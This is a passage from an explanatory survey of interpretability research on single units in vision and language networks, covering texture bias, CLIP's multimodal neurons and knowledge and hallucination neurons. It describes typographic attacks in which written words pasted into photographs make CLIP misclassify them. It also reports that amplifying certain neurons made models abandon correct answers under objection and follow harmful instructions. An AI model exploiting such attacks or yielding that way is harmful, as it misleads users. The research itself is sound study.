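Training minimizes the loss, so a negative α discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. In one network, discouraging them raised accuracy on new images by more than two percentage points. In another, reducing selectivity to two fifths of its usual level did not lower accuracy, and reducing it to about a twentieth lowered accuracy by about two points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether selectivity had merely shifted from single units to combinations of units, and found that it seemed to have decreased there as well.

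Networks can therefore classify images well with very few class-selective units. This is compatible with the removal experiments, since a normally trained network may depend on units that a differently trained network doesn't need. The penalty targets class selectivity, so the low-selectivity networks may still contain good detectors for features that many classes share.

If selective units are unnecessary, it is puzzling that training produces them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 as it learned ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell over the next few. Discouraging selectivity from the start made the final network significantly less accurate, but discouraging it only from the fifth pass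 on made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units provide a crude shortcut to the answer early in training, when the network is still close to linear, and that most of the selective units in the finished network are left over from this phase.

They also removed units at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In the early and middle layers, this always did less damage than removing random units, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues. In the last group of layers, selectivity stayed high throughout training, and removing the selective units did more damage than removing random ones. The snow and mountain units that VGG-16 needs to recognise ski resorts are also in its last convolutional layer.

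## What an object detector picks up: texture, shape, and written words

VGG-16 is much worse at recognising ski resorts without its snow and mountain units, but this doesn't show exactly what in a photograph activates those units. Similarly, a unit that responds to cats may be responding to fur, whiskers, a cat-shaped outline, or even a sofa in the background. Researchers can find out which one matters by making images that separate these features.

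### A cat with an elephant's skin

The circuits for dog heads and cars suggest that networks recognise objects by assembling parts into shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture. They used style transfer, a method that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The source images came from 16 everyday categories, and all four networks tested had classified every one correctly.

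Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the shares were:

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50's top prediction for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant". The shares exclude answers that matched neither category, which were common among both people and networks.

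Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. The preference for texture therefore comes largely from the training images, not from the network's design. The network trained on restyled images had the correct class among its top five predictions for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while the one trained on ordinary photographs did so for only 16.4% of restyled images. A network learns whatever details help to predict the labels, and texture is enough for many ImageNet classes.

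### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot use the overall shape of an object at all. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 whose receptive fields never grow beyond a small square. A BagNet computes the evidence for each class in every patch separately and averages it over the image:

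score(c) = (1/P) · Σₚ w_c · h(p)

Here P is the number of patches, h(p) is the list of activations for patch p, and w_c holds the weights for class c. The score is an average, so a patch's position in the image doesn't matter. For example, a photograph of five loose wheels would give more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

A BagNet with patches 33 pixels wide had the correct class among its five best guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was still 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Geirhos and colleagues found that a BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 70.0% on ordinary photographs but only 10.0% on restyled ones, even after training on restyled images.

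The patches that gave the most evidence for a class sometimes showed something other than the object. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. A response to fingers therefore satisfies Freiesleben's coactivation condition for "tench" on most ImageNet photographs, but would not satisfy it on a photograph of a tench in a pond.

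A BagNet shows only what is possible, so Brendel and Bethge also compared it with ordinary networks. They scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis method that roughly preserves which local patterns occur but not where. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise. So VGG-16 detects small patterns well and largely doesn't need their arrangement to classify an image. Deeper networks were more sensitive to combinations of distant parts.

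However, small patches can contain small shapes as well as texture. Much of the BagNets' evidence came from the edges of objects and the eyes and legs of animals.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Some useful patterns may be neither textures nor shapes that a person would recognise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

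E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ that an adversary may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose f, the value of a faint pattern, averages 0.5 in cats and −0.5 in dogs, so that ρ is 0.5. If an invisible change to the image can shift f by 1 in either direction, the worst-case average is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the pattern is useful but not robust. If the change can shift f by only 0.2, the worst-case average is 0.3, so the pattern is robust.

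To find out whether networks use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues imperceptibly altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen wrong class. They then relabeled the photograph with that class. To a person, the new training set looks like clear photographs with random labels. A new network trained on it nevertheless classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% by chance and 95.3% after normal training.

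In a harder version, every image in a class got the same wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labeled "cat". The visible content of the training images was then consistently misleading, but the new network still classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

This is strong evidence that such patterns exist and that networks can learn from them, but it is less clear what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that they are as useful as ordinary features, arguing that a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone if they were. The patterns also don't explain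 every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) attributes some examples to blind spots in a particular network's weights.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Cue-conflict images show which cue a network follows when two cues indicate different objects. In ordinary photographs the cues indicate the same object, and a network might depend heavily on a cue that it would not follow in a conflict. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

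They also objected that the "texture" in the original images often included colour and pieces of outline, and that it covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more area than the shape. They added that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

In the new experiment, twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. Burgert and colleagues disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the squares, and local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained:

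| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 performed fairly well with reduced texture but not with the finer shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

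These results conflict less with the patch experiments than the title suggests. The squares in the 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them cuts through about 98% of the 33-pixel patches a BagNet would use. Both studies indicate that ordinary networks depend on small patterns and can do without much of the overall arrangement. They differ on whether to call these patterns texture or local shape, and the two teams define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape.

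A reply in July 2026 questioned the comparison itself. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that shuffling may do more damage simply because it destroys more of the information that distinguishes the categories. They measure this information with a fixed set of hand-designed image statistics. If J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage from a change to the images is

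SDI = 1 − J_changed / J_original

If J falls from 2 to 1, for example, the damage is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues compared blurring, which reduces texture, with warping, which disrupts shape, at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

Besides matching the damage, Jiang and colleagues replaced the earlier study's shuffling with warping and its edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur. Even before they matched the damage, four of the five networks did worse with blur than with warping at the representative settings. Blurring also removes some shape information. By Burgert and colleagues' own measure, images kept about 66% of it after blurring and 80% after the edge-preserving filter. The reversal may therefore come partly from the choice of transformations,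 and Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on that choice.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the cue-conflict score instead. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score also considers only a few of the labels a network can give. When the researchers allowed every label, convolutional networks recognised the shape in just 4% of the original cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. Most of the images were poor examples of both, but the networks still recognised texture more often than shape, so this problem doesn't explain their preference for texture.

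Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate, clearly recognisable images of shapes and textures. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference. The result shows that ResNet-50 can use both cues where each is informative, but not which one it uses for cats.

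Texture may not explain the whole difference between networks and people. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) altered small photographs so that a ResNet-18 still classified them correctly even though their texture no longer had any measured similarity to the original. Some edges survived. A vision transformer recognised the altered images less well than a second convolutional network did. Vision transformers rely more on shape, so the transformer should have done better if a preference for texture explained why others cannot recognise such images.

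### From a network's answers to its units

All these experiments measure the network's final answer, and a network that prefers texture there can still have units for shape. InceptionV1, for example, chose texture in more than two thirds of the cue-conflict answers that counted, yet it contains a car detector that requires windows above wheels. The last layer may give such units less weight than texture units, or the repainted images may activate them only weakly.

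*Shape or Texture* (2021) estimated how many neurons in convolutional networks encode shape and how many encode texture. It also trained a separate module to recover an object's shape, pixel by pixel, from a layer's activations. As Jiang and colleagues note, work of this kind found that intermediate layers can encode shape even when texture determines the network's output.

Conversely, a unit may be a good detector of something the network should not rely on. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) asked people to judge whether units in a network's second-to-last layer highlight a core part of an object or something that merely accompanies it (a spurious feature). *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with five units for each. People judged 4,370 of the class-unit pairs to be core and 630 to be spurious. For 357 classes, at least one of the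 five units was spurious, and for 15 classes all five were.

The judgement applies to a pair of unit and class because a unit can be spurious for one class and not for another. A unit that detects fingers perfectly would still be spurious for "tench" because of how the network uses it. The method relies on networks trained to resist adversarial changes, whose units tend to be easier to interpret, so the proportion may differ in ordinary networks.

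### Units that respond to pictures and words

CLIP, which learned from captions rather than a fixed list of classes, came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' experiment. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also found that image models trained with language guidance rely more on shape in cue-conflict images.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) used feature visualizations, photographs and pictures of written words to examine a convolutional version of CLIP, mostly the last convolutional layer of the part that processes images. One unit responds to spiders, people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of the character and an image of the word "spider". By contrast, a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to people's faces hardly responds to drawings or text.

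The Spider-Man unit resembles the human neuron that responded to Halle Berry's face and written name. Goh and colleagues found a unit for *Friends* that responds to Jennifer Aniston, but they did not find one specifically for her. They compare these units to topics because most also respond to related things, though more weakly.

A unit for Donald Trump illustrates this. The team sorted about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, but images of his vice president, Mike Pence, also activated it, less strongly. The unit's activation therefore doesn't show whether the subject appears in a photograph, a cartoon or writing, and a moderate activation doesn't identify the subject either.

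Such units are common but not universal. The team could interpret 76% of a sample of 50 units from the layer. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the team could not make sense of the remaining 6%.

### How the units combine into an answer

Goh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's units to see how they could be used to classify photographs. The classifier uses only about three units per ImageNet class. Its top five guesses included the correct class 56.4% of the time, which is poor by modern standards but remarkable for so few units. Many units help identify a whole group of classes. For example, a bird unit counts as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and storks, so the classifier needs other units to tell them apart.

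CLIP can also classify images according to a written description, without further training. If x is the list of unit activations for an image and t the list of numbers that represents the text, the score is approximately

score = xᵀWt / (‖x‖ · ‖t‖)

where W is a table of weights and the denominator adjusts for the lengths of the two lists. For a given text, Wt assigns one weight to each unit, so the text determines which units count for or against a match. The formula simplifies CLIP's last step by ignoring where things are in the image.

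The team used it to find which units contribute to words for emotions. "Bored" combines a unit for relaxation with one for grumpiness, and "surprised" combines units for celebration and shock. To check this, they artificially raised the activation of each emotion's most important unit while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word rose. Like the removal experiments, this tests a unit's functional role, though only when the image has no other content that could counteract the unit's effect.

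### Written words that change the classification

Because many units respond to a thing and to its name alike, a written word can make CLIP misclassify a photograph. Goh and colleagues added a word in eight places to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the classification changed to the class they had chosen:

| Added text | Intended class | Success |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
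| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only about 7% to 8% of the pixels. Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too.

Three of these texts, "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs, do not name the class. The team found them by looking for units that respond to particular text, and then predicted how the text would affect the classification. The finance unit, for example, responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. The attacks are therefore evidence that what a unit responds to can predict the network's mistakes, but they do not cleanly test any single unit, because a written word also activates other units.

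CLIP keeps some information about writing, since the same layer contains units for spelling, such as one that responds to words ending in "-ing". But the information that a word is only a label is either missing from the layer or has too little influence on the answer.

### Missing units and offensive associations

CLIP can also recognise things for which nobody has found a unit. OpenAI, which developed the model, reports that CLIP often recognised San Francisco in staff members' own photographs, sometimes down to the neighbourhood. The researchers found no San Francisco unit, and the city did not seem to be a simple combination of units such as "California" and "city" either. They suspect that the information lies in a direction across many units or in some more complicated arrangement. Most of the people CLIP recognises also have no unit of their own. Even a complete list of units would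 therefore miss much of what the network can recognise.

Some units encode offensive associations. OpenAI describes a "Middle East" unit associated with terrorism, an "immigration" unit that responds to Latin America, and a unit that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI attributes these associations to biases that CLIP learned from its training text, which came from the internet.

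A unit's strongest responses can hide such problems. Goh and colleagues sorted more than 400 images for a unit they had labelled "East Africa". The strongest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national symbols, but the much more common medium activations mostly reflected people's ethnicity.

The associations also extend beyond single units. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares the activations that pictures of different words produce across the whole layer, after subtracting the average for 10,000 English words. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, "Muslims" scored 0.52 when compared with "Terrorist", the highest score the team observed for any word that doesn't contain "terror". Removing one offensive unit would probably not remove the association.

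## Single neurons in language models

CLIP's units respond to written words only when the words appear in a picture, but networks that process text directly also contain units with recognisable meanings. Early examples come from recurrent networks, which preceded transformers. These networks read a text one character at a time and carry a set of numbers forward from each character to the next.

### Cells for quotation marks and line length

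Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained such networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the source code of Linux. They concentrated on the LSTM, a type of recurrent network with memory cells. At step t, a cell's value is

c_t = f · c_{t−1} + i · g

where g is new content, and f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the text. With f = 1 and i = 0, the cell keeps its old value. An opening quotation mark could therefore set a cell to 1, and the cell could hold that value until the quotation ended.

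Karpathy and colleagues found cells that tracked particular features of the text. One cell was active inside quotations. Another started each line at a high value and fell with every character until the next line break. In the Linux code, some cells were active inside comments, and one rose as the code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell tracked a passage of about 230 characters, although the training method could only pick up connections across 100 characters, so it had generalised beyond the quotations it was trained on. The evidence consists of selected passages coloured by activation. Karpathy and colleagues did not switch the cells off, so they tested whether the cells were active alongside these features but not whether the network used the cells.

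### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a larger LSTM, with 4,096 units, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which is roughly one character. They then used its units to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. A simple classifier using all the units was right 92.88% of the time, compared with 92.30% for a threshold on a single unit.

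They also had the network write reviews while holding this unit at 1 or −1. The reviews were positive at 1 and negative at −1, although some of the negative ones also contained positive sentences. This is evidence that the unit affects what the network writes, but it comes from random samples rather than a measured success rate.

Radford and colleagues suggest that sentiment helps predict the rest of a review, which would explain why the network learned it. They note that an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which may encourage features to align with single units, as the nonlinearity in a transformer's MLP layers does. OpenAI's *unsupervised sentiment neuron*, a post about the same work, reports weaker results on long documents and on text unlike reviews.

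From the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88%, Radford and colleagues inferred that one unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by removing the unit from the classifier's input and training the classifier again. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two sets of short film reviews, one of customer reviews and the longer IMDB reviews:

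| Units available to the classifier | Film reviews (SST) | Film reviews (MR) | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit barely changed accuracy. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets did better on the SST reviews than the sentiment unit did. The other units therefore carry much of the same information as the sentiment unit, which is why adding them to it helps little.

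However, they removed the unit only from the classifier, not from the language model. Their experiment shows that information about sentiment exists elsewhere in the network, but not whether the network would still write consistently positive or negative reviews without this unit. The two studies are compatible if the network encodes sentiment redundantly, with one unit that tracks it unusually clearly.

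Donnelly and Roegiest also found a weakness in the earlier study, which used the units' values at the end of the text. Those values depend heavily on the last words. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every SST review lowered the full classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 52.2%. Averaging each unit's values over the whole review avoided the problem. According to *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, a single direction mostly captures sentiment in transformers, but a direction may combine many units.

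### Sparse probing

Radford and colleagues found their unit by checking how much each unit contributed to a classifier. Sparse probing turns this into a systematic search. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a network's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success shows only that the information is somewhere in the layer. A k-sparse probe can use at most k neurons:

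p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_k a_k + b)

Here a₁ to a_k are the activations of the chosen neurons, and σ turns the total into a probability. If a probe with k = 1 works well, one neuron is enough to detect the property.

Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion sets of three. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) first shortlisted the neurons whose average activation differed most between text with and without the property. For small k, they used an algorithm that provably finds the best set on the shortlist. For larger k, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated until k neurons remained.

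They applied the method to seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to more than 100 features in ten categories. The features included the language of a text, parts of speech, and people's occupations. They measured success with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of actual cases it detects. A neuron with high recall but low precision may respond to something broader than the property, or to several unrelated things, while one with high precision but low recall may respond to something narrower.

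A neuron can have a high F1 score for a property and still respond to other things, because the score depends on which examples without the property are tested. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section titles, which are too rare in randomly chosen text to affect the score much. Probing linked another neuron to the names of ice hockey players, but on closer inspection it seemed to respond to Canada.

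### Neurons for French, Go and patents

Gurnee and colleagues expected single neurons to represent contexts, such as the language of a whole passage, because a context affects the prediction of nearly every word in it. They found neurons, mostly in middle layers, that were active almost only in French text, in US patent documents, or in code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go code.

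They then set each neuron to zero and measured the change in the model's loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the actual next token. In the smallest model, removing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and left other text nearly unaffected. This neuron satisfies both of Freiesleben's conditions about as well as any single unit in an image network does. But in the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons compared with about 12,000 in the smallest, removing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Other neurons in the largest model may carry the same information, or the model may depend less on a separate signal for French.

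The neurons also do not match their features exactly. The French neuron is active on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments. Gurnee and colleagues call the neurons seemingly monosemantic but say this is extremely difficult to prove, because a neuron may also respond to something too rare to show up in a sample of text.

### Word pairs shared among many neurons

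A language model receives "social security" as two tokens, but the phrase has a meaning that neither word has alone. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 such pairs and found many neurons in the early layers that each seemed to detect one pair almost perfectly. In a larger sample of text, however, each of these neurons also responded to many unrelated word combinations.

One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors", among many other things. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most were German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at those 20 examples would miss nearly everything else it responds to.

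The model can still detect a pair by combining neurons. Suppose three neurons each output 1 for "social security" and for a hundred other pairs, but no other pair activates more than one of them. The sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else, so a threshold of 2 identifies the pair exactly. Only one pair of words can end at a given position, so the outputs for different pairs never add together. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other combinations they observed, although none of the three was a reliable detector on its own.

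A feature can also need several neurons when each neuron has a single clear meaning. A model could recognise athletes with one neuron for each sport, or a living female footballer by combining neurons for "living", "female" and "football". A probe with k = 1 would fail in both cases.

Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons, but parts of speech and word pairs hardly changed. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some general detectors also split into more specific ones as models grow. For example, a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code, and shouting, where a small model has one neuron for words in capitals.

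### Neurons that recur in independently trained models

If a neuron's meaning were an accident of training, another model trained from a different random start would be unlikely to contain the same neuron. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron i in one copy, they searched each of the other copies for the neuron whose activations over 100 million tokens correlated most strongly with it. They then calculated the excess correlation:

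excess(i) = average over copies m of (max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ̄_ij)

Here ρ_ij is the correlation between neuron i and neuron j of copy m, and ρ̄_ij is the correlation after randomly mixing the neurons in each of copy m's layers. The subtraction removes the similarity expected even if single neurons were no more meaningful than random directions, as in Bau and colleagues' rotation test.

Only about 1.3% of the neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 (1,253 of 98,304) had an excess above 0.5, compared with 4.2% in the small GPT-2 and 1.3% in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Dravid and colleagues later found that shared neurons make up a smaller proportion of larger vision models, which would fit the difference between the two GPT-2 models. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the Pythia model is closer in size to the small GPT-2 than to the medium one.

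Most of the recurring neurons fell into a few families:

- **Single tokens.** These neurons respond to one word or piece of a word. Some respond to a letter and to tokens that begin with it, and 18 of the 26 letters have such a neuron.
- **Previous token.** One neuron is active almost only when the token before contained a comma.
- **Position.** These neurons respond to how far into the text a token is, whatever the token.
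- **Syntax.** These neurons respond to negation, plurals or particular verb forms.
- **Topic or context.** Examples include neurons for medical text and for places in Canada or Japan.

Other neurons are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons lower it. A suppression neuron for years is more active when the next token is a year, so someone who looked only at when it is active might conclude that it promotes years. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it responds when a year is plausible but not certain, and helps keep the model from being overconfident.

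A few neurons, called "entropy neurons", change how confident the model is without favouring any particular token. They have a clear function but do not stand for anything in the text. Just before the output, the model divides its residual stream by a measure of the stream's spread. An entropy neuron adds a large amount to the stream in a direction that has little direct effect on token scores. This increases the spread, so the division shrinks all the scores together. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving the scores changes these to 73% and 27% but keeps their order.

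Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what these models do. The small share of recurring neurons is only indirect evidence for this, because a neuron without a counterpart may still have a clear meaning, and the cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues also found many near-duplicate neurons, including 105 that respond to the start of a text.

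Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five small GPT-2 models through training. The share of recurring neurons rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through to 5.7% at three quarters, and over 80% of them still counted as recurring at later checkpoints. Removing all the recurring neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while removing all the others had little effect. Losing about 94% of a model's MLP neurons almost without harm would be remarkable, and the paper does not explain how this is possible, so the comparison needs to be repeated.

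### "Knowledge neurons" for single facts

A model that completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" must get the answer from its weights. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons responsible for single facts in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. For each neuron, they calculated

Attr = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where w̄ is the neuron's actual activation, P(w) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has activation w, and P′ is the rate at which this probability changes with w. The calculation raises the neuron step by step from zero to its normal activation and adds up the effects on the answer.

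They repeated this for several wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly for most wordings, to exclude neurons that respond only to a particular one. An average of 4.13 neurons remained per fact. This number partly reflects their choice of cut-off, which they adjusted until the average for each kind of fact lay between two and five.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. But the method almost guarantees a drop. For a single neuron, the integral works out to

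Attr = P(w̄) − P(0)

which is exactly how much probability the answer loses when the neuron is set to zero. Dai and colleagues had therefore selected neurons whose removal lowers the probability of the answer.

The evidence that the neurons are specific to a fact is more informative. On average, two facts of different kinds shared 0.09 neurons, while two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23. The neurons were also more active on web sentences that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin, with "Dublin" hidden, than on sentences chosen only because they mentioned Ireland.

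### Do knowledge neurons store knowledge?

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of other plural words too, such as "both" and "several", and of "scattered", which is not a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. They conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

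The edits also rarely changed the model's answer. Setting the number neurons to zero reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Reliable control may require more neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

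Niu and colleagues also examined ROME, a method that rewrites MLP weights instead of switching off neurons. ROME nearly always changes the answer to the edited question. After one edit, GPT-2 XL named Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. Someone who believed the new fact would apply it in both directions and to synonyms, so Niu and colleagues argue that MLP layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

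This is a strong objection to the claim that a few neurons contain a fact. It is a weaker argument that MLP layers store no knowledge, because a model could store a fact separately for each direction and wording, and an edit to one copy would leave the others unchanged.

More recent work looks for neurons that represent a person or place instead of a single fact. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) asks about different attributes of the same person or thing instead of rewording one question. It finds that a few early-layer neurons often give the model access to the facts it has learned about that person or thing. These neurons resemble the Jennifer Aniston neuron more closely than Dai's do, but the result does not hold for everyone or everything tested, and the model may also have other ways to access the facts. The facts themselves could be stored elsewhere, which would be compatible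 with *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026).

*Darkness Visible* (2026) distinguishes neurons that direct information from neurons that store it. It describes 27 neurons in one MLP layer that can be read individually because they help direct the model's processing, and about 3,040 others that store knowledge in a form too entangled to read one neuron at a time.

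### Hallucination neurons in newer models

Researchers have also used sparse probing on much larger models than Pythia. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. It covered six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 70 billion parameters. A probe trained on general-knowledge questions selected fewer than one neuron in a thousand. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe selected about one in 100,000 and used them to identify false answers to new questions with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the same number of random neurons.

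The selected neurons also worked on biomedical questions and, in five of the six models, on questions about invented things. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, with 43.1% for the selected neurons and 50.6% for random ones.

Increasing the neurons' activations generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues therefore think the neurons represent a tendency to comply with the user rather than factual error itself. If they are right, "hallucination neuron" is misleading in the same way as "cat" was for the whisker unit. Both labels describe something that often accompanies what the neuron responds to.

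Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma. They used stricter labels, keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. Again, a handful of the 348,160 neurons predicted false answers, very well for biomedical questions but only slightly better than chance for one set of web questions.

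The neurons' effect on answers was much smaller. Setting nine of them to zero in Gemma lowered its accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so perhaps only one percentage point of the drop is specific to the selected neurons. The drop is also odd, since one might expect fewer false answers without hallucination neurons. One possible reason is that the test counted refusals as wrong. Another is that Cavus and colleagues selected every neuron the probe used, including any that indicate a correct answer, whereas Gao and colleagues changed only those that indicate a false one.

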